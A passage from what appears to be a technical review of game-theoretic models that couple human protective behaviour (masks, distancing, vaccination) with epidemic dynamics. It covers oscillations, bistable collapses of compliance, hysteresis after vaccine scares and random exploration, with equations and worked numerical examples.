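When people switch behaviour faster, waves are more frequent and lower, but the final size of the epidemic changes little. *To isolate or not to isolate*, a study of COVID-19, also found that faster social learning can lead to several waves. It assumes that healthy people change their minds about supporting closures more slowly than sick people do about isolating, because people may lose their jobs when businesses close.

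Amaral and colleagues expect transmission between a quarantined person and someone living normally to be higher than between two quarantined people, but the formula in their simulations does the opposite. When β_N = 5, it gives a rate of 0.3 for the mixed pair and 1 for two people in quarantine, so a quarantined person is safer with someone who lives normally than with someone else in quarantine. The waves would probably appear anyway, since other models produce them too, but their exact number and height might depend on this formula.

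### Behaviour much slower than infection

If behaviour changes much more slowly than infection spreads, people keep the habits they had when the outbreak began. Liu and colleagues study this case first in their six-compartment model. They argue that it fits influenza and measles, which can spread within days.

Their equations describe a single outbreak if immunity is made permanent. Suppose that R0 is 3, half of the population always complies, and the precaution halves transmission in a contact for each of the two people using it. The outbreak then infects 80% of those who do not comply and 56% of those who do, or 68% overall. Without precautions it would infect 94%, so both groups benefit.

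Liu and colleagues' own results are about endemic infection, because immunity in their simulations is temporary. With fixed habits, prevalence falls as more people comply or the precaution becomes more effective, and it rises with the transmission rate β. For example, if half of the population complies, doubling β from 5 to 10 per week raises long-run prevalence from 4.5% to 5.8%. When people can change their behaviour, nobody complies at β = 5 and about 60% do at β = 10, so prevalence is nearly the same, at 5.7% and 5.6%. At β = 5, prevalence is therefore lower when half of the population complies out of fixed habit, because imitation leads everyone to give up the precaution.

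Once people could switch, the initial level of compliance had only a slight effect on long-run prevalence, as did slowing behaviour change by up to 50 times. Liu and colleagues conclude that the size of an outbreak depends more on transmission and the effectiveness of precautions than on how quickly people respond. This is reasonable for endemic levels, because a slow population has unlimited time to adjust, but it does not apply to the peak of a single outbreak. In Poletti and colleagues' model, a population that imitates too slowly reacts only after the peak, or not at all.

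## When behaviour and infection rise and fall in cycles

In a single outbreak, immunity eventually ends the waves. If births or fading immunity keep adding susceptible people, the waves could go on forever. Whether they do depends mainly on how quickly precautions affect infections, and on whether precautions become more or less attractive as more people take them.

### Why the simplest cycles die out

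Consider an SIS infection in which full compliance would prevent a share α of transmission. The payoff difference is rI − c, where r converts prevalence into perceived harm and c is the cost of precautions:

dI/dt = β(1 − αx)(1 − I)I − γI

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(rI − c)

At the partial-compliance equilibrium, prevalence is c/r and each case infects exactly one other person, so β(1 − αx)(1 − I) = γ. The Jacobian there is:

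| Effect on | of higher prevalence | of higher compliance |
|---|---|---|
| the rate of change of prevalence | −β(1 − αx)I | −αβ(1 − I)I |
| the rate of change of compliance | κrx(1 − x) | 0 |

The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is −β(1 − αx)I. It is always negative and the determinant is always positive, so small disturbances die out. This is true however fast people imitate one another, because κ does not appear in the trace. The Bendixson–Dulac test, applied as in the model of Satapathi and colleagues, rules out larger cycles too.

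The two off-diagonal entries drive the oscillation, while the trace acts like friction on a pendulum.

Suppose that β = 2.5, γ = 1, α = 0.8, c/r = 0.2 and κr = 10, with time measured in infectious periods (the average length of an infection). At equilibrium, prevalence is 20% and compliance is 62.5%. The trace is −0.25 and the determinant is 0.75, so the eigenvalues are −0.125 ± 0.857i. The imaginary part gives a cycle length of 2π/0.857, or about 7.3 infectious periods. The real part determines how much the oscillations shrink. Over one cycle, their amplitude falls to exp(−0.125 × 7.3), or about 40% of its earlier value. If prevalence peaks 5 percentage points above equilibrium in one wave, it peaks about 2 points above equilibrium in the next.

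If people imitated one another ten times faster, a cycle would take only 2.3 infectious periods, and each wave would be 75% as large as the one before. More waves would occur before the oscillations died out, but their amplitude would still halve every 5.5 infectious periods.

However, damping can be very weak when prevalence is low, because the trace also equals −γI/(1 − I). If precautions were a twentieth as burdensome, equilibrium prevalence would be 1%, and a disturbance would take 137 infectious periods to halve. For an infection that lasts a week, that is more than two and a half years. A new variant or a change in the weather would probably start another wave before then, so the cycles might look permanent in data even though they die out in the model.

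### Small delays are enough to sustain cycles

This result assumes that people respond to today's prevalence and that their precautions work at once. Suppose instead that they respond to a perceived prevalence M, which follows actual prevalence with an average memory of 1/a:

dM/dt = a(I − M).

In the example, the eigenvalues λ then satisfy

λ³ + (a + 0.25)λ² + 0.25aλ + 0.75a = 0.

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the equilibrium is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. This requires a > 2.75, or an average memory shorter than 0.36 infectious periods. For an infection that lasts a week, small oscillations grow if the average memory is longer than two and a half days.

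A delay between infection and infectiousness has a similar effect, because precautions taken today cannot stop people who caught the disease last week from becoming infectious. If this delay were as long as the infectious period in the example, oscillations would persist once κr exceeded about 27, but would still die out at κr = 10. The delay in de Meijere and Martin's self-isolation model has the same effect when people imitate quickly.

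### Bauch's vaccination model

Childhood vaccination involves a much longer delay. In Bauch's 2005 model, which Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*, set out in full, parents choose whether to vaccinate their newborns. Vaccinating has a payoff of −r_v, the perceived risk from the vaccine. Not vaccinating has a payoff of −r_n·m·I, where r_n is the perceived risk from an infection and m is the sensitivity to prevalence. The equations are

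dS/dt = μ(1 − x) − βSI − μS

dI/dt = βSI − γI − μI

dR/dt = μx + γI − μR

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(ωI − 1).

Here μ is both the birth rate and the death rate, and x is vaccine uptake, the share of newborns whose parents vaccinate them. The constant ω is m·r_n/r_v, so the threshold prevalence is 1/ω. The imitation rate κ is δ·r_v, where δ combines how often parents compare their choices with how readily they switch. A vaccinated child stays vaccinated, but uptake can still fall because the parents of later newborns may decide differently.

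Uptake does not appear in the equation for infections and affects them only through the supply of susceptible children, which changes slowly. If people live for 75 years on average, newborns add 1.3% to the population each year. Even if uptake fell from 90% to zero overnight, the drop could raise the susceptible share by at most 1.2 percentage points a year. Parents who stop vaccinating therefore see few consequences for some time. Once an epidemic starts, a return to vaccination does not protect the older children who missed it.

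If the threshold is above the prevalence that the disease would have without a vaccine, nobody vaccinates in the long run. Otherwise there is an equilibrium with partial uptake:

I = 1/ω, S = 1/R0, x = 1 − 1/R0 − (γ + μ)/(μω),

where R0 = β/(γ + μ). The Routh–Hurwitz criterion for this equilibrium simplifies to

κωx < β.

When κωx rises above β, the equilibrium undergoes a Hopf bifurcation. The real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues changes from negative to positive, so trajectories spiral away from the equilibrium instead of into it. In Bauch's model they approach a limit cycle, in which epidemics and recoveries in uptake alternate indefinitely.

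In a population with a life expectancy of 75 years and no vaccine, about 23 people in 100,000 would be infected at any time with a disease that has an R0 of 10 and lasts a week. If parents have a threshold of 10 in 100,000 (ω = 10,000), equilibrium uptake is 51%, and cycles begin when κ exceeds about 0.10 per year. Imitation at this rate is so slow that, even with prevalence at twice the threshold, the odds that a parent vaccinates would take ten years to grow by a factor of 2.7. The cycles at this value of κ last about 3.8 years.

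Greater sensitivity to prevalence raises uptake but makes cycles more likely. If m doubled, making the threshold 5 in 100,000, uptake at equilibrium would be 70%, and cycles would start at a κ of 0.04 per year. Chang and colleagues add that the swings get larger as either κ or ω increases.

A higher perceived vaccine risk raises κ and lowers ω by the same factor, so the risk cancels out of κω and affects stability only through uptake. Halving the perceived risk would raise uptake from 51% to 70%, and cycles would start at a 28% lower δ. Reassuring parents would thus reduce average infection but make uptake somewhat less steady. If the perceived risk instead rose to more than 2.3 times its original value, nobody would vaccinate in the long run and there would be no behavioural cycle. Bauch and Bhattacharyya later fitted a related model to British vaccine scares.

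### Can people imitate too fast for cycles?

In Bauch's model, cycles persist at every imitation rate above the critical one. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) describes a variant in which they occur only at intermediate rates. Parents in this variant judge the vaccine by the total number of reported side effects, which grows with uptake:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(h(I) − x),

where h(I) rises with prevalence. For each level of prevalence there is now an uptake, h(I), at which parents stop switching. If they imitate very fast, uptake is always close to h(I) and there is no behavioural delay. If they imitate very slowly, uptake hardly changes during an epidemic. Bauch's payoffs provide no such stopping point, because uptake goes on rising towards 100% for as long as prevalence is above the threshold.

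The same pattern appears when parents respond to new cases. In *A geometric analysis of the impact of large but finite switching rates*, Della Marca, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2023) proved that the endemic equilibrium is then either stable at every imitation rate or unstable only between two critical rates, with a Hopf bifurcation at each. Their model also includes a public campaign that persuades some parents directly. At a given prevalence and uptake, the campaign adds damping because uptake no longer depends on imitation alone.

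Even when the equilibrium is stable at high imitation rates, uptake may not follow the disease closely. In simulations of a childhood disease with an R0 of 18 and an imitation rate ten times the recovery rate, every run approached the equilibrium. But in three of four cases, uptake first came so close to 100% that hardly any refusers were left to copy. For some months to many years afterwards, uptake differed from the level that current incidence would justify.

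More choices can also make the system more stable. *Statistical physics of vaccination* describes a model by Bhattacharyya and Bauch in which parents can vaccinate at birth, wait until the child is four, or never vaccinate. Early and late vaccination often oscillate in opposite phases. An epidemic encourages parents to vaccinate early, infections fall, waiting becomes attractive again, and the disease returns among the youngest. Even so, the model is more stable than the version with two choices.

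In *Imitation dynamics in vaccination under partial and temporary immune protection*, Doutor, Castelhano and colleagues (2026) found regular and chaotic oscillations when immunity fades slowly or protects well against reinfection, provided that parents imitate each other quickly. If immunity is short-lived and the vaccine seems to have large drawbacks, parents soon stop vaccinating. Their payoffs depend on how much the vaccine lowers the chance of infection, and a vaccine that wears off quickly lowers it very little.

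### When precautions pay more as others join in

Delay is not the only way to remove the damping. In the SIS example, the payoff difference depends only on prevalence, which is why one entry of the Jacobian is zero. Suppose now that the payoff difference D also depends on compliance. Let D_I and D_x be the amounts by which it rises per unit of prevalence and compliance. The zero becomes κx(1 − x)D_x, and the trace is positive if

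κx(1 − x)D_x > γI/(1 − I).

Precautions must therefore become more attractive as more people take them (D_x > 0), and people must imitate fast enough for this to outweigh the friction. The equilibrium then loses stability through growing oscillations, as long as the determinant stays positive:

αβ(1 − I)I·D_I > D_x·γI/(1 − I).

If D_x is too large to meet this second condition, the equilibrium separates populations heading for more compliance from those heading for less.

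In the numerical example, the first condition requires D_x to exceed about a tenth of r. This means that a rise of ten percentage points in compliance would have to make precautions more attractive by at least as much as a rise of one percentage point in prevalence does. That is not a large effect, but infection risk alone makes precautions less attractive as compliance rises, as in Saad-Roy and Traulsen's mask model. A positive D_x has to come from something else, such as social approval, or employers who allow home working once enough staff ask for it.

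In *SIS epidemics coupled with evolutionary social distancing dynamics*, Paarporn and Eksin studied a model of this kind in which people meet in pairs, and the payoff from distancing depends on prevalence and on whether the other person also distances. With no disease, distancing is never the better choice. At 100% prevalence, its payoff advantage over normal behaviour is 2 if the other person behaves normally. In simulations where the advantage was 8 if the other person also distanced, oscillations died out, but when it was 15, the population approached a limit cycle.

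The condition above explains the difference. At the equilibrium with a shared advantage of 8, D_x is −0.26, so higher compliance still makes distancing less attractive. With a shared advantage of 15, D_x is +0.13, just enough to make the trace positive. Paarporn and Eksin did not restrict the payoffs at high prevalence or derive them from infection risk, so their cycles follow from assuming that shared distancing is this rewarding and are not evidence that it is.

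Social influence does not always lead to cycles. In the vaccination model in *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* (Voinson, Billiard and Alvergne, 2015), conformism slowed the response to the disease but did not cause oscillations. Oscillations arose for moderately contagious diseases because people with different opinions of the vaccine processed the same epidemiological information differently.

### Why published models seem to disagree

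Much of the apparent conflict between models comes down to two assumptions:

| Model | When behaviour affects transmission | Payoff of protection as compliance rises, at fixed prevalence | Oscillations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks (Saad-Roy and Traulsen) | At once | Falls | Die out |
| Self-isolation (de Meijere and Martin) | After people fall ill and decide | Unchanged | Persist if imitation is fast |
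| Vaccination (Bauch) | Slowly, through births | Unchanged | Persist if imitation is fast |
| Vaccination judged by side effects (Della Marca and colleagues) | Slowly, through births | Falls | Persist at most at intermediate imitation rates |
| Distancing with a large shared benefit (Paarporn and Eksin) | At once | Rises | Persist |

Khazaei and colleagues reported in 2021 that distancing can lead to growing oscillations. According to Paarporn and Eksin, that model uses the same payoff framework as theirs but adds a stage in which people are infected but not yet infectious. It thus has two possible sources of instability, the shared benefit and the delay from the added stage. The oscillations cannot grow forever, because compliance and prevalence must stay between 0% and 100%. They either settle into a limit cycle or bring the population ever closer to the extremes.

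*Oscillatory dynamics in the dilemma of social distancing*, by Glaubitz and Fu (2020), models waves within a single outbreak that leaves people immune. The waves stop once the population has passed the herd immunity threshold. They resemble the repeated waves in Amaral and colleagues' quarantine model more than Bauch's permanent cycles.

### Seasonal transmission

Seasons can sustain cycles even in a system that would otherwise settle. Flores, de Azevedo-Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Seasonal social dilemmas*, add them to Saad-Roy and Traulsen's model of precautions:

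β(t) = 50 − 30·cos(2πt/12),

where t is in months. Transmission rises from 20 per month at the start of the year to 80 in the middle. People respond to their own risk of infection, so the threshold moves with the season. The first person to take precautions gains from them only if prevalence is above 9.6% in the low season, but above 2.4% at the peak.

When people imitate each other quickly, they take precautions earlier in the year, but they also drop them sooner, while transmission is still high enough to cause another outbreak. This makes the late-year peak higher. When behaviour changes sixteen times more slowly, many people remain careful out of habit after precautions are no longer worthwhile, which prevents the late peak. Ideally, compliance would rise quickly at the start of the season and decline slowly at the end. Flores and colleagues came close to this pattern by letting people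 occasionally switch at random, which kept some compliers for others to copy but meant that compliance could never reach 100%.

Seasons can also make the waves irregular. Madeo and Mocenni (2021), in *Evolutionary Game Theoretic Insights on the SIRS Model of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, combined temporary immunity with a payoff difference that changes sign at a fixed prevalence. At the equilibrium, compliance has no effect on the payoff difference, and without seasons their simulations always settled. They then let the transmission rate vary over the year by a fraction ε above and below its average:

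| Seasonal variation (ε) | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2% | Repeats every year |
| 9% | Repeats every 3 years |
| 11% | Repeats every 6 years |
| 11.9% | Chaotic |

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range forecasts of the next wave become useless, even though the equations contain no randomness. The model is chaotic with a modest seasonal variation of 12%, but this may well depend on how extremely fast behaviour changes in it. With no disease, the odds of compliance would fall by a factor of 2.7 every two and a half days.

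With a seasonal variation of 60% and a lower threshold, Madeo and Mocenni found that the disease disappeared after several waves. This result needs caution because they also show that, without seasons, both disease-free states are unstable when R0 is above 1. Seasonal variation around the same average does not change this, so compliance would eventually collapse and any remaining infection would grow again. Extinction is plausible only if prevalence drops so low between waves that the last infected person recovers without infecting anyone. The equations cannot represent this because they allow fractions of a person to be infected.

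## Saturating risk and social pressure: sudden collapses of protection

In most of the models so far, precautions become steadily more worthwhile as infections rise. But precautions that only partly work can become pointless when infections rise far enough, because the chance of infection cannot exceed 100%. Someone who expects to catch the disease with or without a mask has little reason to wear one.

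Let z be a person's expected exposure, the average number of times their contacts would infect them over some period if they could catch the disease repeatedly. If these events are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−z), so the chance of infection is 1 − exp(−z). A precaution that blocks a share α of exposures raises the chance of escape to exp(−(1 − α)z).

*Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay*, by Longzhao Liu and colleagues (a different group from the Liu and colleagues of the six-compartment model), puts these probabilities into the payoffs:

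payoff of protective behaviour = −c − C(1 − exp(−(1 − α)z))

payoff of normal behaviour = −C(1 − exp(−z))

Here c is the cost of precautions and C the cost of an infection. The payoff difference is

D(z) = C[exp(−(1 − α)z) − exp(−z)] − c.

With c = 1, C = 6 and α = 0.5, it rises and then falls:

| Exposure z | Chance of infection without precautions | With precautions | Reduction (percentage points) | Payoff difference |
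|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 10% | 9 | −0.48 |
| 1.39 | 75% | 50% | 25 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 12 | −0.30 |

Precautions are worthwhile only if they lower the chance of infection by more than c/C, or 16.7 percentage points, which they do for z between 0.47 and 3.11. Below that range there is little risk to avoid, and above it most people catch the disease anyway.

A nonlinear payoff difference makes people abandon precautions at high prevalence only if it eventually falls as prevalence rises. In *Game-theoretic modeling of collective decision-making during epidemics* (2020), perceived risk can also be a nonlinear function of prevalence, but the incentive to take precautions grows as the disease spreads, so high prevalence never drives people to abandon them.

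### From full compliance to none

The model combines these payoffs with an SIS infection. With time measured in infectious periods, the equations are

dI/dt = R0(1 − αx)(1 − I)I − I

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)D(z), where z = ωR0·I.

The factor ω is 1 if people judge the infection rate correctly. Precautions protect only the person who takes them. With the values above, the long-run outcomes are:

| R0 | Compliance | Prevalence |
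|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | 69% | 24% |
| 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 100% or 0% | 56% or 78% |
| 6 | 0% | 83% |

Nobody takes precautions until R0 reaches 1.48. Between 1.48 and 2.47, compliance rises and holds exposure (R0 times prevalence) at 0.47, so prevalence falls from 32% to 19%. The model of Satapathi and colleagues shows the same overcompensation. Everyone complies once R0 reaches 2.47, and prevalence then rises with R0 again. Above an R0 of 5.11, compliance drops to zero and prevalence jumps from 61% to 80%.

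The collapse feeds itself. As people abandon precautions, infections rise, which makes precautions even less useful to those who still take them.

When R0 is between 4.10 and 5.11, the system is bistable, so the outcome depends on how many people comply at the start. At R0 = 4.5, for example, precautions are worthwhile if everyone complies, which gives an exposure of 2.5, but not if nobody does, which raises it to 3.5. A temporary mask requirement could therefore have a permanent effect by moving the population from one stable state to the other. But a population that has given up precautions because R0 rose above 5.11 will not resume them until R0 falls below 4.10.

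Longzhao Liu and colleagues call the collapse a social dilemma because it suits individuals but increases infections. This description fits the payoffs just above the limit. At R0 = 5.2, a healthy person's payoff is −5.79 if everyone complies and −5.91 if nobody does, yet anyone who stops complying while the others continue gains 0.03. Above an R0 of about 5.45, however, a healthy person has a higher payoff when nobody complies than when everybody does. Universal precautions would still lower prevalence, but by the model's measure of risk, they would burden healthy people more than they benefit them.

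The drop is also abrupt only if people have similar numbers of contacts. In simulations on a network where a few people have very many contacts, compliance declined more gradually. The best-connected people face the highest exposure and are the first to benefit from abandoning precautions, while people with few contacts still benefit from keeping them.

### What makes a collapse possible

The benefit of a precaution is greatest at z = −ln(1 − α)/α. If it does not exceed the cost even there, nobody takes precautions at any R0, and there is nothing to collapse. Setting the payoff difference above zero at that point gives the condition

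C/c > ((1 − α)/α) · exp(−ln(1 − α)/α).

An infection must therefore cost more than 4 times as much as a precaution that blocks half of exposures. The threshold ratio is about 12 for a precaution that blocks 20% of exposures and 1.9 for one that blocks 80%.

Better protection also delays the collapse. With C = 6, people abandon precautions that block half of exposures at an exposure of 3.1, and those that block 80% at about 9. If protection is perfect, the collapse never happens, because people who take precautions have no chance of infection at any exposure. The benefit of precautions is then C(1 − exp(−z)), which keeps rising towards C as exposure increases.

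Steinegger, Arenas and colleagues (2019), in *Pulsating-campaigns of human prophylaxis driven by risk perception palliate oscillations*, had already found an upper limit of this kind. In their SIS model, people compare the infected share of the protected population with that of the unprotected population. If illness lowers a person's payoff ten times as much as protection does, and protection halves the risk, their formula for a well-mixed population implies that people take up precautions only when R0 is between 1.3 and 7.7. The upper limit goes to infinity as protection becomes perfect.

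### Why exaggerating the risk can backfire

Overestimating the infection rate encourages precautions at low exposure, as it does with linear payoffs, but at higher exposure it can push perceived exposure past the upper limit.

With R0 = 2.3 and the other values unchanged, about 90% of people comply and prevalence is 21% if they judge the infection rate correctly. If they overestimate it by a factor of 1.6, everyone complies and prevalence falls to 13%. But if they overestimate it by a factor of more than about 2.4 and few of them comply at first, precautions do not spread and prevalence settles at 57%. At R0 = 6, people who perceive half the true rate all take precautions, which lowers prevalence from 83% to 67%.

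Longzhao Liu and colleagues conclude that aggressive public health messages can be counterproductive when the infection rate is high. This follows for messages about how easily the disease spreads, but not for messages about how harmful it is, because raising the harm from infection (C) in their formula always makes precautions more attractive. Raising C from 6 to 60 increases the upper limit on exposure from 3.1 to 8.2. In simulations by Steinegger and colleagues, campaigns that raised the perceived severity of infection dampened epidemic waves, and were more effective when run only while prevalence was rising.

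### Pressure to conform

People also care about what others do. Longzhao Liu and colleagues add a social payoff of η(2x − 1) to protective behaviour and η(1 − 2x) to normal behaviour, so each person gains by siding with the majority. The payoff difference becomes

D(z) + 2η(2x − 1).

In the results above, η was 0.001, too small to matter. The analysis of stronger pressure uses R0 = 1.8, C = 7 and κ = 5. With η = 0.001, the first waves die out, about 59% of people comply and prevalence settles at 21%. With η = 0.1, the waves continue forever.

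These cycles start when η exceeds about 0.054. Above this value, conformity's pull towards precautions grows enough as they spread to overcome the damping, which is the condition derived for SIS models in general. Weak conformity is enough, since at this η, going from no compliance to full compliance changes the payoff difference by only 0.22, about a fifth of the cost of precautions. With slower imitation (κ = 1 instead of 5), cycles would not start until η reached about 0.23.

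Once a majority complies, conformity keeps people careful for a while after infections have fallen. When the majority breaks up, it works the other way, and infections can rise a long way before precautions return. If hardly anyone complies, prevalence approaches 44%, and compliance grows at the rate

κ(0.547 − 2η).

With η = 0.1, compliance grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.6 infectious periods. The same growth takes 4.3 periods with η = 0.25 and 29 with η = 0.27. The cycles therefore lengthen as social pressure increases, and the population spends more of each cycle near peak prevalence. Above η = 0.273, compliance shrinks because anyone who starts taking precautions loses more from standing out than they gain in protection. Compliance then vanishes and prevalence remains at 44%. A more harmful disease extends the range of η that produces cycles at both ends.

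Conformity could also preserve precautions. With these values, universal compliance would eliminate the disease, since each case would then infect only 0.9 others. If η were above 0.5, full compliance would be stable even with no disease left, because the social penalty for dropping precautions would outweigh the burden of taking them. A population that started near full compliance would stay free of the disease, while one that started with little compliance would remain at 44%.

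A model can produce such results without payoffs. In *Coupling opinion dynamics and epidemiology* (Goetz, Krueger and colleagues, 2025), healthy people drift towards whichever of two opinions has more supporters, and everyone who catches the disease switches opinion because their previous behaviour failed to protect them. This model also has several stable outcomes and, for some parameters, limit cycles. A careless person who falls ill might plausibly become careful. Some careful people who fall ill might conclude that precautions are useless, but it is less plausible that all of them would stop being careful.

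### Vaccines that only partly work

Whether an imperfect vaccine can cause a collapse depends on how it fails. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Imperfect Vaccine Aggravates the Long-Standing Dilemma of Voluntary Vaccination*, assume that the vaccine protects some recipients completely and the rest not at all. The benefit of vaccination is then the vaccine's effectiveness times the risk to an unvaccinated person. As in the smallpox game, vaccination becomes less attractive as more people get vaccinated, so uptake has a single stable level.

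Other vaccines, called leaky, reduce each recipient's exposure without removing it, and so produce the same saturating risk as masks. Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*, simulate repeated epidemic seasons with such a vaccine. People decide before each season whether to vaccinate, and afterwards compare their outcome with someone else's. In one example, R0 is 2.5 and the vaccine blocks 40% of exposures. If nobody vaccinates, an epidemic infects 89% of the population, and a lone vaccinated person would have a 74% risk of infection. If everybody vaccinates, each person's risk is 58%, and a lone refuser's would be 77%. The vaccine therefore lowers a person's risk by about 15 percentage points when nobody else has it and by just over 18 when everyone else does.

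This small difference is enough to make uptake depend on its own history, an effect called hysteresis. Solving their equations gives two stable outcomes, no vaccination and full vaccination, if people see the vaccine as between about 15% and 19% as bad as an infection. Suppose the figure starts at 10% and everyone vaccinates. A scare that raises it to 20% drives uptake to zero, and uptake stays there when reassurance lowers the figure to 17%, although people would have accepted the vaccine at 17% before the scare.

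Chen and Fu introduced the argument in 2019. According to Neuroscience News' *Study Explains Public Resistance to Vaccinations*, they used it to explain why whooping cough vaccine uptake in England and Wales took from 1978 to 1992 to recover from 30% to 91%, when about a year should have been enough under ideal conditions. The Communication Initiative's *Imperfect Vaccine and Hysteresis* reports that, in their model, a flu vaccine would need to be more than 50% effective to achieve high uptake.

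The whooping cough example is weak evidence for hysteresis. In the model, uptake stays low until the perceived cost falls below the lower limit and then jumps, whereas actual uptake rose over many years. Slow imitation or a gradual loss of fear could produce the same delay even if there were only one stable outcome. A better test would be whether parents refuse the vaccine at a level of perceived risk they accepted before the scare.

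Hysteresis can also arise from beliefs about the vaccine instead of its leakiness. In *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk* (2022), the vaccine seems more dangerous when fewer people take it. The two stable levels of uptake have the form

1 − C/(R0(C − V)),

where V is the perceived cost of the vaccine, which is low in one state and high in the other. With R0 = 5, uptake is 78% if V is a tenth of C and 33% if V is seven tenths of C. Conformity can sharpen the response too. *Modeling Epidemic Dynamics of Mutant Strains with Evolutionary Game-based Vaccination Behavior* (2026) found that in groups with low risk perception and strong conformity, uptake was close to zero when the cost coefficient of the vaccine exceeded 0.3, but rose sharply towards full coverage below that.

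### Fixed and changing beliefs

Fu and colleagues also tested how much a few sceptics could affect everyone else. They placed 2,500 simulated people on a grid, where each could infect and imitate only four neighbours. Fifty of them, or 2%, permanently believed that the vaccine carried an extra cost equal to a tenth of the cost of infection. This raised the average perceived cost of vaccination by only 0.2% of the cost of infection, yet the vaccine cost at which uptake collapsed fell by more than half. Refusal spread by imitation from the sceptics to neighbours who did not believe in the extra cost.

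The damage was much smaller when beliefs could also spread and change. Sceptics started as half of the population but ended as 6% or less, even under the worst conditions, and almost none of them vaccinated. Uptake was only slightly more fragile than with no sceptics.

The payoffs largely explain this recovery. A vaccinated sceptic feels worse off than a vaccinated neighbour without such beliefs, so others rarely copy the sceptic. In reality, a belief can spread without making its holders better off, and an alarming story about a vaccine may travel further than a reassuring one. The result for fixed beliefs does not depend on how beliefs spread, but it comes from a grid where every sceptic keeps influencing the same four neighbours.

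### Would people really give up?

Protection collapses in the SIS model only when exposure is extreme. At the upper limit of 3.11, a person who takes no precautions has a 96% chance of catching the disease within one infectious period. In an SIR outbreak where people don't change their behaviour, exposure peaks at R0 − 1 − ln(R0), which reaches 3.11 only if R0 is about 5.9. For the 2009 swine flu, with an R0 of 1.4, exposure would peak at 0.06, so people would have to overestimate the infection rate by a factor of about fifty to pass the limit.

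The result also depends on the period over which people weigh costs and risks, which is one infectious period in this model. Suppose that an infection lasts a week and people decide day by day. At z = 4, a day of precautions costs 1/7 and lowers that day's risk of infection from 44% to 25%. This reduction is worth 1.1 units, so they would continue. They would be ignoring the chance of catching the disease later in the week anyway, but a longer view doesn't necessarily justify giving up. Someone who expects to catch an SIS disease repeatedly can still benefit from catching it less often. If precautions cost them something only while they are healthy, the average cost per infectious period at z = 4 is 4.3 with precautions and 4.8 without, and precautions are worthwhile at any z above 0.5. If they also had to bear the cost while ill, precautions would be worthwhile only for z between 1 and 2.

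Giving up protection makes more sense if infection is permanent, because nobody can catch the disease twice. The best evidence that people do this comes from HIV. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death* (Kerwin 2022) reports an experiment in Malawi that told randomly chosen people the true average risk of HIV transmission, which is low. Sexual activity rose slightly on average but fell sharply among those who had believed the risk to be very high. The 2018 version of the paper estimates that a 1% increase in perceived risk reduces risky sex by 2.3% among people with the lowest risk beliefs and increases it by 2.9% among those with the highest. *The Effect of HIV Infection Risk Beliefs on Risky Sexual Behaviors* (2014), an earlier version, derives this fatalism from the same two conditions that produce the collapse, high perceived risk and imperfect control over it. But the mechanism differs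 in part, because people who believe HIV spreads easily may think they already have it.

Evidence from COVID-19 is less direct. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* cites a study by Akesson and colleagues in which people who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to take precautions. In *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors*, a South Korean survey, fatalism was associated with perceived severity and with people's confidence in their ability to protect themselves, but all the measured factors together explained only 3% of the variation in fatalism. More than 90% of respondents often or always wore masks, washed their hands and covered their coughs.

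## Noisy choice, foresight and contact networks

The models so far mostly assume that people copy one another, weigh only present drawbacks and risks, and mix at random. Real people also experiment, make mistakes, think ahead and have their own circles of contacts. Changing one assumption at a time can show which predictions depend on it.

### Trying things out

Under pure imitation, a behaviour that nobody practises cannot return. Srivastav, Shen and Tanimoto (2026), in *When imitation meets exploration*, let people also switch at random, at a rate η that does not depend on payoffs. (In the previous section, η stood for conformity.) This creates a flow of η(1 − x) into protective behaviour and a flow of ηx out of it, so the replicator equation becomes

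dx/dt = κx(1 − x)D + η(1 − 2x).

If nobody complies, the last term equals η, and some people start to take precautions at once.

In the running example, with a threshold of 5% and κ = 0.5, suppose that 1% of people switch at random each week. Compliance then never falls below about 1%. Once prevalence jumps to 10%, half of the population complies within about four weeks, however long the preceding quiet period. Without this random exploration, reaching half after 12 quiet weeks would take more than 16 weeks from the jump. Even if only 0.1% switch at random each week, it takes about six weeks. Exploration also removes the odd result in Schecter's model that an outbreak starting from very few cases provokes no response.

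The long-run level of infection hardly changes. With partial compliance, imitation now has to balance the random flow, so the payoff difference is slightly above or below zero. At η = 1% a week, prevalence settles at 4.8% if 20% of people comply and at 5.2% if 80% do.

Random switching also dampens oscillations. At the partial-compliance equilibrium, it subtracts

η[x/(1 − x) + (1 − x)/x]

from the trace of the Jacobian. The previous sections included an SIS example with an equilibrium prevalence of 1%, in which a disturbance took 137 infectious periods to halve. If 1% of people switch at random per infectious period, it halves in about 31.

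Srivastav and colleagues apply the equation to vaccination. Some people in their model always accept the vaccine, while the rest do so at half the rate. With their baseline costs, always accepting has the higher payoff only when prevalence exceeds 20%. Solving their equations without exploration gives a prevalence of 3.7%, so unconditional vaccinators disappear. With η = 0.01, they make up 3% of the population and prevalence is 3.2%. With η = 0.1, they make up about 20% and prevalence falls to 0.5%.

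Exploration, which Srivastav and colleagues present as beneficial, can help or harm depending on where the population starts. Random switching pulls compliance towards 50%, because people are equally likely to switch in either direction. It therefore helps when imitation would protect fewer than half of people and does harm when imitation would protect more.

### Errors in copying

Randomness can also come from mistakes in copying. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) distinguishes a constant rate of random switching from a mutation matrix, whose entries give the probability that someone who copies one behaviour ends up with another.

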